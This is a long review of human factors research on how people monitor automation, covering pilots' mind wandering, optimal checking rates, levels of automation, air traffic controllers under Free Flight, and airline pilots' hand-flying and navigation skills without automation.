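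It is harder to tell whether the ten minutes gave participants practice or only made them more alert. Kessel and Wickens's former controllers had steered for three days, long enough to learn how the cursor responded. Ten minutes with an engine display can't teach much, and spotting a malfunction on one requires less knowledge of how a system responds to inputs than steering does. The participants therefore probably didn't gain a much better internal model. But increased alertness alone should fade quickly, and the researchers found the improvement across the later periods of automation, which totaled 40 minutes.

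The ten minutes of manual control may instead have put the engine display back into the participants' routine of looking from one task to the next. The experiment can't confirm this, because no group had a rest or ten minutes of another new task at the same point. If either had helped as much, the manual control would have been unnecessary.

The 1996 result suggests that the short spells of manual control Bainbridge proposed for preserving skills could also improve monitoring, even in people whose skills are intact. But the simulation lasted an hour and a half, so the result does not show how often an operator would need to take over during a working week.

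### What pilots think about while the automation works

In *Thoughts in flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) had eighteen Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a simulated descent towards New York's Kennedy airport, crossing two points at assigned altitudes. The pilots could let the flight management computer plan and carry out the descent, or decide for themselves when to descend and set the altitude and speed on the autopilot. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task, about something else to do with the flight, such as planning ahead, or about something unrelated, such as dinner.

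| Situation when the experimenter asked | Task at hand | Rest of the flight | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation (24 answers) | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| More automation (120) | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing an assigned altitude or speed (28) | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting it (116) | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Operating the automation (43) | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Not operating it (101) | 24% | 52% | 25% |

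More automation gave pilots more time to think ahead, as its supporters promise, and was not associated with more unrelated thoughts. Pilots' minds wandered when the flight was going well and they had nothing to operate. This fits the idea that people withdraw attention when they see no need for it.

The evidence is thin in places, with only 24 answers from pilots using less automation and only two unrelated thoughts from pilots who were missing a target. The pilots also chose their own level of automation, so those who chose more may have differed from the others. Casner and Schooler expected more mind wandering on real long-haul flights, because their test was short and demanding and the pilots knew somebody was assessing them.

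Their 2015 study measured whether mind wandering and other distractions led pilots to miss things. It concerned a division of work that airlines adopted after a 1972 crash, in which an Eastern Air Lines crew became absorbed in a failed indicator light and didn't notice their aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. One pilot flies while the other monitors and calls out as the aircraft climbs or descends to its assigned altitudes.

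Casner and colleagues had also tested these 16 pilots with faulty instruments. While monitoring, the pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), and only one pilot made every callout. They did no worse on the last callout of a flight than on the first, although each flight lasted about 16 minutes, long enough for most of the usual decline in performance to appear.

Casner and Schooler think this was because the pilots rarely watched without interruption. An experimenter found them talking or operating equipment in 22% of checks. Pilots made 82% of the callouts when they were free to monitor, but only 42% (11 of 26) when they were busy with something else.

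They also reported unrelated thoughts 36% of the time. The effect of these thoughts on callouts depended on the phase of flight. During the descent from cruising altitude, one assigned altitude follows another without a break. Pilots who reported unrelated thoughts shortly after a callout was due in this phase had made 68% of those callouts, compared with 91% for pilots who were thinking about the flight. Nearer the airport, air traffic control assigns altitudes one at a time, with gaps between them. In this phase, pilots with unrelated thoughts had made 92% of the callouts (12 of 13), compared with 70% (16 of 23) for pilots who were thinking about the flight. Pilots seem to have saved their daydreaming for the gaps, which suggests that they had some control over it.

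The study also compared the two roles when the autopilot was flying, so both pilots were in effect watching it. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 41% of the time when they were the monitoring pilot and 21% when they were the flying pilot. Elsewhere the paper gives a lower count for what seem to be the same answers from monitoring pilots, which would reduce their figure to 33%. With either figure, the flying pilot was more attentive despite not moving the controls. Part of the advantage of active control may therefore come from being responsible for the aircraft, in addition to any information the pilot gets from steering. Monitoring pilots' minds wandered about a third of the time whether their colleague flew by hand or used the automation.

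These results don't measure how well people detect rare failures. Callouts come up several times on every flight, and a pilot who forgets to make one may still have seen the altitude. But if pilots miss a quarter of the routine events they expect, there is little reason to be confident that they will catch unexpected ones. Mind wandering may also do longer-term harm. Casner and colleagues found that pilots' wandering thoughts during automated flight were associated with how well they managed the mental parts of flying by hand.

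### How often a watcher ought to look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missed failures don't prove complacency. A person with several tasks must look away from each some of the time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. They argued that researchers should work out the best rate of checking and call people complacent only if they check less often than that.

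Suppose a person monitors a machine. Each look costs $1 in attention taken from other work, and each fault costs $100 a minute until she next looks and notices it. If she looks every *T* minutes, the looks cost 1/*T* dollars a minute. A fault goes unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes on average, so *f* faults a minute cost 100 × *f* × *T*/2 dollars a minute. The total cost is lowest when *T* = √(2 ÷ (100*f*)).

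| | One fault in 200 minutes | One fault in 20,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best time between looks | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Faults noticed within one minute | 50% | 5% |

A machine that fails a hundredth as often should be checked a tenth as often. If an experimenter counted only the faults that people reported within a minute, someone who checked at the ideal rate would be credited with catching 5% of the rare faults and would seem extremely complacent.

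*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of reasoning to a flight simulation with one automated task. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention, finds the one with the lowest penalty, and compares it with data from an earlier experiment. In this model, unlike the example above, the best way of checking did not depend on how reliable the automation was. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently, but became more efficient over time. The paper argues that this is inconsistent with complacency, which one would expect to grow as people come to trust the machine.

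The model gives some support to each side. The participants fell short of the best strategy, as the complacency account requires. But a person can fall short by checking too often as well as too rarely, and the result depends on the penalties the researchers choose.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) defended the concept of complacency by explaining it in terms of attention. They argued that it arises when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention, as they did in the 1993 experiment. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. They linked it to automation bias, the tendency to make errors when a decision aid is wrong, either by failing to act because the aid gave no prompt or by following its bad advice.

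If their account is right, complacent people aren't merely lazy or inexperienced. But it doesn't by itself rebut Moray and Inagaki's argument, because a person who divides her attention in the best possible way will also neglect an automated task when other tasks are more pressing.

In the 1996 experiment, participants detected more automation failures after ten minutes of manual control, while doing the same other tasks as before. If their tracking and fuel management got no worse, they must have been checking the automation too little earlier, and so were complacent even by Moray and Inagaki's standard. If those tasks suffered, participants may only have shifted attention from them to the automation.

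If a pilot checks the automation less often than she should, her airline could help by teaching her better habits or giving her a spell of manual flying. If she already checks as often as her other duties allow, she needs fewer duties or an alarm, and telling her to be more vigilant will only make her neglect something else.

### Varying how often the automation fails

The most direct way to study how the rarity of failures affects detection is to vary how often the automation fails and measure how many failures people catch. The results of such experiments conflict. Gawron reports an experiment by Parasuraman's group in which people detected fewer failures when the automation was more reliable.

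*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) did not find this pattern. Ninety-six participants monitored several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, under high and low workload. Detection hardly changed with reliability, though it was worse under high workload. Eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention roughly equally among the displays.

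The equal division of attention may explain why detection stayed the same. People who see several displays side by side may scan them all in a regular pattern, which would give the most reliable one as much attention as the rest. Someone monitoring a single reliable machine doesn't have less reliable ones beside it to keep her scanning.

Participants in the same study overlooked problems the automation had missed about two and a half times as often as they overlooked its false alarms. A false alarm draws attention, but after a missed problem the display still looks normal, so the person has to check the underlying readings to notice it. The airline pilots in the 1968 simulator study had similar trouble noticing that an autopilot had stopped.

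Automation that is 95% reliable still fails one time in 20, far more often than automation on an airliner. Experimenters use such high failure rates because a participant who encounters only one failure in a session provides only one hit or miss. A study of rare failures would need a very large number of people, most of whom would watch for hours without seeing a failure.

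## Deciding with an expert system and directing air traffic

In the tracking experiments, people who steered may have noticed failures sooner because they knew what their hands were doing. Many supervisors lack that cue because their jobs consist of judgement and involve little skilled movement. An air traffic controller tells pilots by radio where to fly, and a ship's engineer decides from a set of readings which pump has failed. If people do these jobs better when they are in charge, the benefit has to come from making the decisions.

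### A computer that chooses the route

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied a navigation task in which people compared routes and chose one. An expert system, a program that applies rules like those a human expert would use, could help with the choice. Endsley and Kiris varied how much of the decision the system took over.

| Arrangement | Expert system | Person |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | Does nothing | Compares the routes and chooses |
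| Advice | Recommends a route | Chooses, with or without the advice |
| Consent | Selects a route | Must agree before the system acts |
| Veto | Selects a route and acts unless stopped | May object |
| Full automation | Selects a route and acts | Watches |

Researchers call such arrangements levels of automation. After people had worked at one of the levels for a period, the expert system failed and they had to choose routes without it.

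People who had left the whole decision to the system then took longer to decide than people who had chosen for themselves all along. Sharing the decision with the system did less harm, and the study became a standard argument for intermediate levels of automation, in which the computer helps but the person still takes part.

Endsley and Kiris also measured situation awareness, separating knowing the facts from understanding what they mean for the task. People with automation knew the facts about as well as people who chose for themselves, but they understood them less well. Misunderstanding a number can be dangerous even for someone who reads it correctly. SA Technologies gives a possible example in its slides, the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, in which the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees.

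Endsley and Kiris considered several reasons why automation might reduce awareness. People may pay less attention because they are bored or complacent, get less feedback than they would by doing the job themselves, or receive the same information but process it passively. Endsley and Kiris thought passive processing was the most likely cause. Their results on awareness fit this, since people who had stopped paying attention would probably have missed the facts as well.

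*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a passive information processor as someone who observes what another person or a computer does and agrees or disagrees with it. In an invented example, a driver can take a coast road, a valley road or a motorway. If she has to choose, she weighs the distance and traffic on each, picks the valley road, and remembers that the motorway was a close second. If a computer picks the valley road for her, she only needs to check that it looks acceptable. If the computer then fails and the valley road turns out to be closed, she has to start comparing routes, whereas she would already know the next best one if she had chosen for herself.

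The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Endsley and Kiris found that low awareness and slow decisions went together, but people who had not chosen a route for some time were also out of practice at choosing. That could have slowed them even if they understood the situation. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having some people choose a route before seeing the computer's choice. This would give them both practice at the decision and active processing of the information, so the experiment would also need a group that practised on unrelated routes.

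The decision times in the study measure how quickly people could do the job once the expert system had stopped, not how quickly they would detect bad route recommendations from a system that was still running. A system that keeps giving bad advice could do more harm than one that breaks down, because nothing prompts the person to take over.

### Which part of the job to keep

Kaber and Endsley later divided a job more finely, into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They defined ten levels of automation by giving each of these four functions to the person, the computer or both. At the level they called batch processing, for example, the person generates the options and selects one, and the computer carries it out.

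Thirty students tried the levels in a simulation. Boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen, and the students earned rewards for eliminating them before they arrived. They could never eliminate all the boxes, so they needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times, and each time the student had to work by hand for one minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked the student what was happening in it.

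While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when the computer only helped carry out their decisions. They did worse when it also helped generate options, perhaps because comparing its options with their own took extra time. They let the most boxes reach the centre when they worked entirely by hand.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, reported what seems to be the same experiment in more detail. Automation that carried out decisions helped most in normal running, but it slowed students' recovery when it failed. Automation that selected options lowered students' workload and improved their situation awareness.

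The finding on awareness appears to contradict Endsley and Kiris, whose participants understood less when the computer chose for them. A difference between the tasks might explain this. The students with the boxes were short of time, so a computer that made their choices left them free to look at the rest of the screen. Endsley and Kiris's participants were choosing a route and had little else to look at, so they gained little when the computer chose.

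The results on recovery are easier to reconcile. After the failure in the navigation task, people had to make judgements, and those who had stopped making them were slow. Students in the box task also had to work the controls quickly after a failure, and they were slow if they had stopped working them. In both tasks, people seem to have done worse at the part of the job they had given up. This explanation comes from comparing two experiments that also differed in other ways, so it needs to be tested within one task.

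### Directing aircraft or watching pilots choose

An air traffic controller keeps aircraft apart by telling pilots which routes and altitudes to fly. In the 1990s, planners in the United States proposed a system called Free Flight, in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep clear of one another. The controller would watch and step in if something went wrong. Free Flight would turn active controllers into passive monitors, but pilots, rather than a machine, would take over most of the decisions.

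Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) tested how this change would affect controllers. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a later summary of their study, reports that certified controllers worked in a simulator with an average of 11 aircraft in moderate traffic and 17 in heavy traffic. Every controller worked under both traffic levels and in both roles. In the active role, they looked for potential conflicts (aircraft that were going to pass too close to each other) and gave the pilots instructions to prevent them. In the monitoring role, they only clicked a button when they noticed a conflict.

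Metzger and Parasuraman used the same traffic in both roles, but rotated the map and renamed the aircraft and waypoints so that controllers wouldn't recognise it. A difference between the roles therefore couldn't be due to one having easier conflicts.

The number of participants is uncertain, because the paper's abstract gives 18 and the summary gives 14. The percentages of missed conflicts suggest there were 14. With 16 conflicts each, 14 people would have faced 224 conflicts, and 33 and 146 misses out of 224 would produce the percentages exactly. Metzger and Parasuraman may have left some controllers out of the analysis.

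Controllers missed about 15% of the potential conflicts in moderate traffic and 65% in heavy traffic. Whether they were directing the aircraft or monitoring them made no significant difference to these rates. But they reported conflicts earlier when directing, an average of 251 seconds ahead, compared with 197 seconds when monitoring.

All of that difference came from heavy traffic, where monitoring delayed detection by 118 seconds. The average delay was 54 seconds. If that average counts both traffic levels equally, monitors in moderate traffic must have been about ten seconds earlier than active controllers, because (118 − 10) / 2 = 54. The summary describes the moderate-traffic result as no cost.

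An airliner flying at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute, so a controller who notices a conflict two minutes later has 16 fewer miles in which to turn the aircraft. Controllers also probably have the least time to spare when traffic is heavy.

But in heavy traffic, as in the tracking experiments, the averages leave out the misses. They cover only the third or so of conflicts that controllers noticed, and the two roles may have led people to miss different ones. Active controllers had more warning of the conflicts they caught, but there is no evidence here that they caught more.

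Several things could have given the active controllers the extra warning. A controller who has just sent an aircraft to a new altitude knows where it is going and can check the path ahead for other traffic. This is close to Endsley and Kiris's explanation that people understand a situation better when they decide what happens in it. The active controllers also had a stronger reason to look ahead, because they would have to solve any conflict they found, and conflicts are easier to solve early. The monitors only had to click, and the experiment gave them no use for the time they gained by clicking early. In Casner and Schooler's cockpit study, the pilot responsible for flying was more attentive than the monitoring pilot even though the autopilot was moving the controls. Responsibility may therefore explain part of the difference in both studies.

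Metzger and Parasuraman also asked controllers to recall the traffic. The controllers remembered 17% of the altitudes when directing and 6% when monitoring, but the difference was only marginally significant. They recalled fewer than 30% of the aircraft's positions in either role. Such low scores from skilled people suggest that controllers look up details on the display when they need them instead of trying to remember them. If so, a memory test may reveal little about whether a controller understands the traffic.

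Workload depended on the amount of traffic and not on the role, even though the monitors had no conflicts to solve. Metzger and Parasuraman suggested that active control made the aircraft easier to track, but that solving conflicts offset this benefit. Workload may also have been too high in every condition for the measures to detect a difference.

Other studies of controllers agree in part. *Implications of reduced involvement in en route air traffic control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, moved controllers from active control to monitoring. Their situation awareness was lower when they monitored and fell further as they became busier, but they thought it had stayed the same. If controllers can't tell that they have lost track of the traffic, a supervisor can't rely on them to ask for help. Unlike Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers, these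 controllers reported a lower workload when monitoring.

In *Free Flight and the Air Traffic Controller*, Hilburn and Pekela (1999) summarised four studies in which controllers had difficulty monitoring free-flight traffic. The researchers found that workload depended more on the amount of traffic than on whether it was flying freely, and that the way planners organise the airspace also had an influence. They thought better displays might help.

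Free flight changes the traffic as well as the controller's role. Aircraft that choose their own routes can meet anywhere, rather than at the known crossing points where an experienced controller would look. Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers were not used to such traffic, and the researchers thought that practice, or earlier experience with unstructured airspace such as some military controllers have, might reduce the difficulty of monitoring it.

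Metzger and Parasuraman considered monitoring pilots equivalent to monitoring highly automated equipment, because the controller loses the authority to decide in both cases, but they did not test whether the two are equivalent. A pilot can change her mind, explain her intentions over the radio or make an unusual mistake, whereas software may behave more regularly but can't be questioned in the same way. The experiment is therefore good evidence about controllers who watch pilots but weaker evidence about those who watch a computer.

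Metzger and Parasuraman recommended that controllers keep the authority to separate aircraft and get computer aids that help them find and solve conflicts. Their results support leaving that authority with controllers in heavy traffic. Whether the aids are a good idea depends on how they affect the controllers who use them.

### Diagnosing faults with an aid that asks questions

*Fault management in supervisory control* (Kerstholt and Passenier, 2000) compares two diagnostic aids for maritime students. One aid did the whole diagnosis, while students using the other entered readings themselves. After the researchers removed the aids, the students who had entered readings approached faults in a more structured way, so they seem to have learned a better method. However, the article reports no difference in how well the two groups then performed.

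This may be because the faults were easy enough to solve without a good method, or because the advantage appears only with unfamiliar faults, which people cannot solve from memory. A comparison of 30 students may also be too small to reveal a modest difference. The study gives some support to the idea that people who take part in a diagnosis learn more about diagnosing, but not to the stronger claim that they will cope better when the aid fails.

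In an earlier experiment in the same article, 39 students diagnosed several disturbances at once, some of which were false alarms. The false alarms changed how often the students checked each part of the ship and slowed them in solving the real problems. The students also showed tunnel vision, dealing with one disturbance before looking at the next, which is a poor strategy when one fault is causing another. An operator who monitors many automated systems may face such a chain of faults, and this experiment shows that detecting each fault doesn't guarantee a good response to the chain.

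### Eighteen studies of more and less automation

Individual experiments have given conflicting answers about how much automation is too much, so Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 of them in one analysis. Wickens and colleagues later defended it against criticism from Jamieson and Skraaning.

They classified automation by the stage of work it takes over. A medical system, for example, can draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or deliver it through a pump. The degree of automation is higher when a system covers more stages or later ones, or does more of the work within a stage. Researchers can use this to rank the systems within an experiment, but not to say that one is twice as automated as another.

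For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems by degree of automation and by how well people did with them, treating differences that were not significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

For example, Endsley and Kiris's experiment compared five arrangements, which can be paired in ten ways. Suppose people recover best after no automation and worst after full automation, and the three shared arrangements tie. Three of the ten pairs are then ties, and in the other seven, recovery is worse with more automation. Tau is −7 ÷ √(10 × 7), or −0.84. Onnasch and colleagues gave the study this value for both recovery and situation awareness.

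| Measure | Studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages support the lumberjack effect, the claim that more automation helps in routine work and hurts when the automation fails. The evidence is strong for routine work and weaker for the rest. Of the 11 studies of situation awareness, five found less awareness with more automation, four found no difference and two found more. The average was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the test counted only differences in the predicted direction.

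The table also separates recovery from detection. Its measure of failure covers people who had to take over from automation that had broken down completely. When people failed to notice a mistake by the automation, or followed its wrong advice, Onnasch and colleagues counted this as a sign of poor situation awareness. The analysis's best evidence about noticing bad automation is therefore included in its results for situation awareness, which are the least consistent.

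Onnasch and colleagues thought automation does most harm when it goes beyond analysing information and begins to choose the action. They linked this to the generation effect, the finding that people remember something better if they produced it themselves. In the six studies that compared systems that only analyse information with systems that also choose the action, the average tau was 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery.

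The second figure is less impressive than it looks because only two of the six studies measured recovery (with values of −0.82 and −1), and two of the four people who did the analysis, Onnasch and Manzey, had worked on both. Their idea that people should keep choosing the actions agrees with Endsley and Kiris's experiment but needs support from other laboratories.

### Doubts from the control room

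Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that only four of the 18 studies had participants other than students. One of the four gave Air Force personnel a task outside their expertise, and more automation was associated with worse performance. The other three studied military personnel with relevant experience, en route air traffic controllers and airline pilots. More automation improved routine performance for the pilots but made no difference for the other two groups.

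Only Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 study of controllers measured recovery after a breakdown. It found no relationship between the degree of automation and recovery, or any of the other measures. The analysis therefore contains almost no evidence on whether professionals recover worse from more advanced automation, and this lack of evidence does not prove that they don't.

Jamieson and Skraaning's scepticism came from realistic experiments on nuclear power plants. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists a series of studies that began in 1997, most of them in a simulator at the Halden reactor project in Norway. They argue that results from students with a few hours of training can't predict what happens in complex workplaces, where operators have years of experience and many automatic systems work together.

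They also question whether levels of automation describe real equipment. A pilot can switch the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle on and off separately, so two cockpits may have different combinations without one being more automated overall. Several airlines had policies that ranked their automation in levels, found that the ranking didn't match how the aircraft worked, and switched to policies that let pilots choose a suitable combination. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anybody found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes.

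This objection matters less for experiments like Endsley and Kiris's, where each level adds to the one before, but it matters a lot for a designer who wants to apply the results. "Choose an intermediate level" is clear advice for an expert system that recommends routes, but an airline can't use it to decide which of three switches the pilot should leave off.

Wickens and colleagues replied mainly to Jamieson and Skraaning's 2020 experiment, in which licensed nuclear crews did no worse with more automation. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that the automation never failed and that the crews' ratings supported the lumberjack effect, since operators felt more out of the loop with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings little weight because performance hadn't suffered. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance, so it could not show whether automation's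 benefits in normal running come with costs when it fails.

Neither side's evidence on this point is decisive. Operators may feel out of the loop and still cope, while Willems and Truitt's controllers lost awareness without feeling that they had. Because people can misjudge their own awareness in either direction, the ratings can't replace a test of what operators do when the automation fails. In the nuclear simulator, such a test would have the computerised procedure system give a licensed crew a wrong step, and would measure whether they notice it and how they recover.

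## Airline pilots tested without their automation

Casner and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots without their automation, to find out whether years of supervising machines had weakened the skills that Bainbridge expected supervisors to lose. They suspected that this would depend on the skill. These were the same pilots who missed a quarter of their callouts when monitoring. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment could not show what operators can still do without automation, because the nuclear crews in their simulator kept theirs.

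Flying without automation requires both hand-eye and cognitive skills. Hand-eye skills consist of scanning the flight instruments and moving the controls in response. Cognitive skills include keeping track of the aircraft's position, working out what has to happen next and recognising that an instrument has failed. The autopilot takes over the hand-eye work, while the flight management computer and the alerting system take over much of the cognitive work.

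The seven captains and nine first officers all worked for US carriers and had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year. They flew regularly but were out of practice at particular tasks. All 16 said that their early training had included plenty of flying on "raw data", without the autopilot or flight director. To keep their skills sharp, eleven still switched off the autopilot at least sometimes but left the flight director on. Only two switched off both.

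### Following a route by hand

The pilots flew routes already stored in the flight management computer, using three levels of automation. At the first level, they used the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle. At the second, they followed the flight director by moving the yoke, while the autothrottle controlled the speed. At the third, they flew on raw data and worked the thrust levers themselves.

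Casner and colleagues counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or so far off course that the needle showing the deviation reached the end of its scale. They tested the autopilot only during the arrival, the descent towards the airport, and not during the other two phases, the approach to the runway and the missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away.

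| Assignments missed | Autopilot | By hand, flight director on | By hand, raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival, speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival, altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach, all assignments | – | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 |
| Missed approach, speed | – | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Missed approach, course and altitude | – | 1 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

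In all, pilots missed 19 of 336 assignments (6%) with the flight director and 34 of 336 (10%) on raw data. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills were rusty but mostly intact. The few pilots who strayed from the approach path noticed quickly and gave up the landing, as they should.

The 12 missed speeds during the missed approach, 38% of the total, are the exception. In a missed approach, the pilot has to add power, raise the nose, and follow a new course and altitude within a short time. Casner and colleagues thought this workload had overwhelmed the pilots' scanning and handling.

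Casner and colleagues also contradicted themselves about which condition produced more errors. Their table gives the 38% error rate for raw data, but their text attributes the higher rate to flying with the flight director. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, repeated both versions. The table is probably right. Losing the flight director and the autothrottle should make speed harder to hold, and Casner and colleagues recommended more practice on raw data. If the text were right, the flight director would have been no help in the phase where pilots struggled most.

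During the arrival, pilots who had the autothrottle missed more speeds than pilots who worked the thrust levers themselves, but the difference was not significant. Casner and colleagues suspected that the autothrottle, or the pilots' understanding of it, causes trouble when the autopilot is off. If so, some of the hand-flying errors came from automation that was still on. However, the pilots who controlled the thrust made larger errors, averaging 42 knots compared with 15 for those with the autothrottle.

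### Finding the way without the computer

For the navigation test, pilots had to use radio beacons called VORs instead of the flight management computer. A pilot tunes a receiver to a beacon and selects a line running to or from it, and a needle shows whether the aircraft is on that line. At each point on the route, she has to look up the next step on a chart and reset the equipment. With the computer, she can stop thinking about the route once she has entered it. All 16 pilots had trained with VORs, but none had stayed in practice.

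| Navigation task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tuning the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Holding assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Holding assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the missed approach point | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the missed approach heading | 6 of 16 |

Nearly all the pilots could still work the equipment. They made mistakes later, when they had to check the chart against their position and decide what to do next. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart but did not descend to it. Their altitude errors averaged 4,686 feet, compared with less than 1,000 during the hand-flown arrivals. Three other errors were more dangerous because the pilots descended below the minimum altitude, the lowest the procedure allows without the runway in sight.

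Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error, but this means less than it seems to, because each pilot had ten chances to make one. On raw data, each had 21 chances. If those errors had been spread randomly among the 16 pilots, only one or two would have flown without any. Casner and colleagues do not report how many pilots were error-free on raw data.

The error rates are a better comparison. Pilots made 27 errors in 160 navigation tasks (17%), against 10% on raw data. Even this gap may be inflated, because the four pilots who set the wrong final approach course then flew past the missed approach point too far to the east, so each one's mistake was counted twice. The two kinds of skill differ more clearly in how serious the errors were than in how many there were. A pilot who is 15 knots too fast usually has time to slow down, but one who has lost track of the procedure may not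 know that anything needs correcting.

### Three false instruments

In the last part of the test, instruments gave wrong readings without any warning. When the altimeter lagged or the heading indicator was wrong, pilots could find a correct instrument elsewhere in the cockpit. The third failure was harder because every airspeed indicator gave the same false reading. The researchers caused it by blocking the pitot-static system, the tubes and ports that sense air pressure.

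| Pilots, out of 16 | Altimeter | Heading indicator | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Strayed from the altitude or heading, or reached a stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Pilots said that something was wrong in 47 of the 48 cases, so by this measure detection was almost perfect. They were weaker at the next steps of cross-checking, diagnosing the problem, and keeping the aircraft where it should be.

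Some pilots may have spoken up about a failure only after another warning went off. Casner and colleagues recorded whether a pilot remarked on the problem but not how soon, and other warnings remained on. All 12 pilots who strayed from their altitude set off an altitude alert, and 15 pilots with false airspeed felt the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column when the aircraft is close to a stall. The heading failure is clearer evidence that pilots can notice a problem unprompted, because 15 pilots noticed it and Casner and colleagues mention no alert for it.

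Checking the other altimeters did not reliably keep pilots at their altitude. Seven of the 11 who checked strayed, as did all five who did not. The 12 who strayed had followed the false altimeter instead of the flight director, which was guiding them correctly. Casner and colleagues counted a check only if the pilot mentioned it or turned their head, so they may have missed quick glances. This would explain how 13 pilots diagnosed the faulty altimeter when only 11 appeared to have compared it with another.

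When the airspeed readings were false, at least 14 pilots identified the fault but still flew close enough to a stall to set off the warning. Either they identified it too late or they didn't know what to do about it. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, which helps the wings regain lift, but only five added thrust. Eight pilots resolved the problem after no more than two warnings, and the others had between four and 13.

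Airline simulator training didn't seem to help. Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular refresher courses, and they did no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suggested this might be because airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, so pilots learn those cases but no general method. With such small groups, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

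### What wandering thoughts were associated with

In these sessions too, an experimenter regularly asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Thoughts unrelated to the flight made up 20% of their answers on autopilot, 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director and 7% on raw data. How much a pilot's mind wandered was not significantly associated with how accurately he flew.

Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Squaring 0.56 gives 0.31, so differences in daydreaming statistically account for about 30% of the variation in errors. The correlation is a very rough estimate because it comes from 16 pilots, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.8.

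The association was stronger for the airspeed failure. Pilots who daydreamed more over the whole session also tended to have more stall warnings (r = 0.76, interval about 0.4 to 0.9). A few pilots with eight or more warnings could have strongly influenced this correlation. Casner and colleagues report no such correlation for the other two failures.

They infer that pilots who let their minds drift while the computer flies stop following the flight and lose the skill of following it by themselves. Momentary lapses seem unlikely to explain the navigation errors, because pilots reported unrelated thoughts only 5% of the time when they had no flight management computer. But daydreaming and mistakes could go together even if pilots' habits in the cockpit had not weakened their skills. A pilot who was tired, or who cared little about a five-hour test, might do more of both. So might a pilot who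 had never been good at navigation and left it to the computer for that reason.

An experiment could separate these explanations by asking one group of pilots to follow along actively for several months, for example by estimating when to begin each descent, and then comparing their test results with those of pilots who carried on as before. Casner and colleagues called for research on whether this sort of monitoring preserves skills. They also doubted whether people can be taught to monitor much better, because it is hard to keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails.

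### Whether thinking skills fade faster than handling

Casner and colleagues concluded that well-learned hand-eye skills last, whereas cognitive skills are prone to forgetting. But the study could not show whether a skill had faded, because nobody had tested these 16 pilots before their years with automation, and there was no comparison group of similar pilots who had flown older aircraft. The pilots' former ability has to be guessed from their recollection that they had once trained thoroughly.

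The two kinds of skill are also hard to compare because the pilots had not neglected both equally. Even an airline that insists on full automation usually has its pilots take off and land by hand, and most of these pilots also practised hand-flying with the flight director, but none practised navigating with VORs. Navigation may have suffered more because it had gone longer without any practice, not because it is easier to forget.

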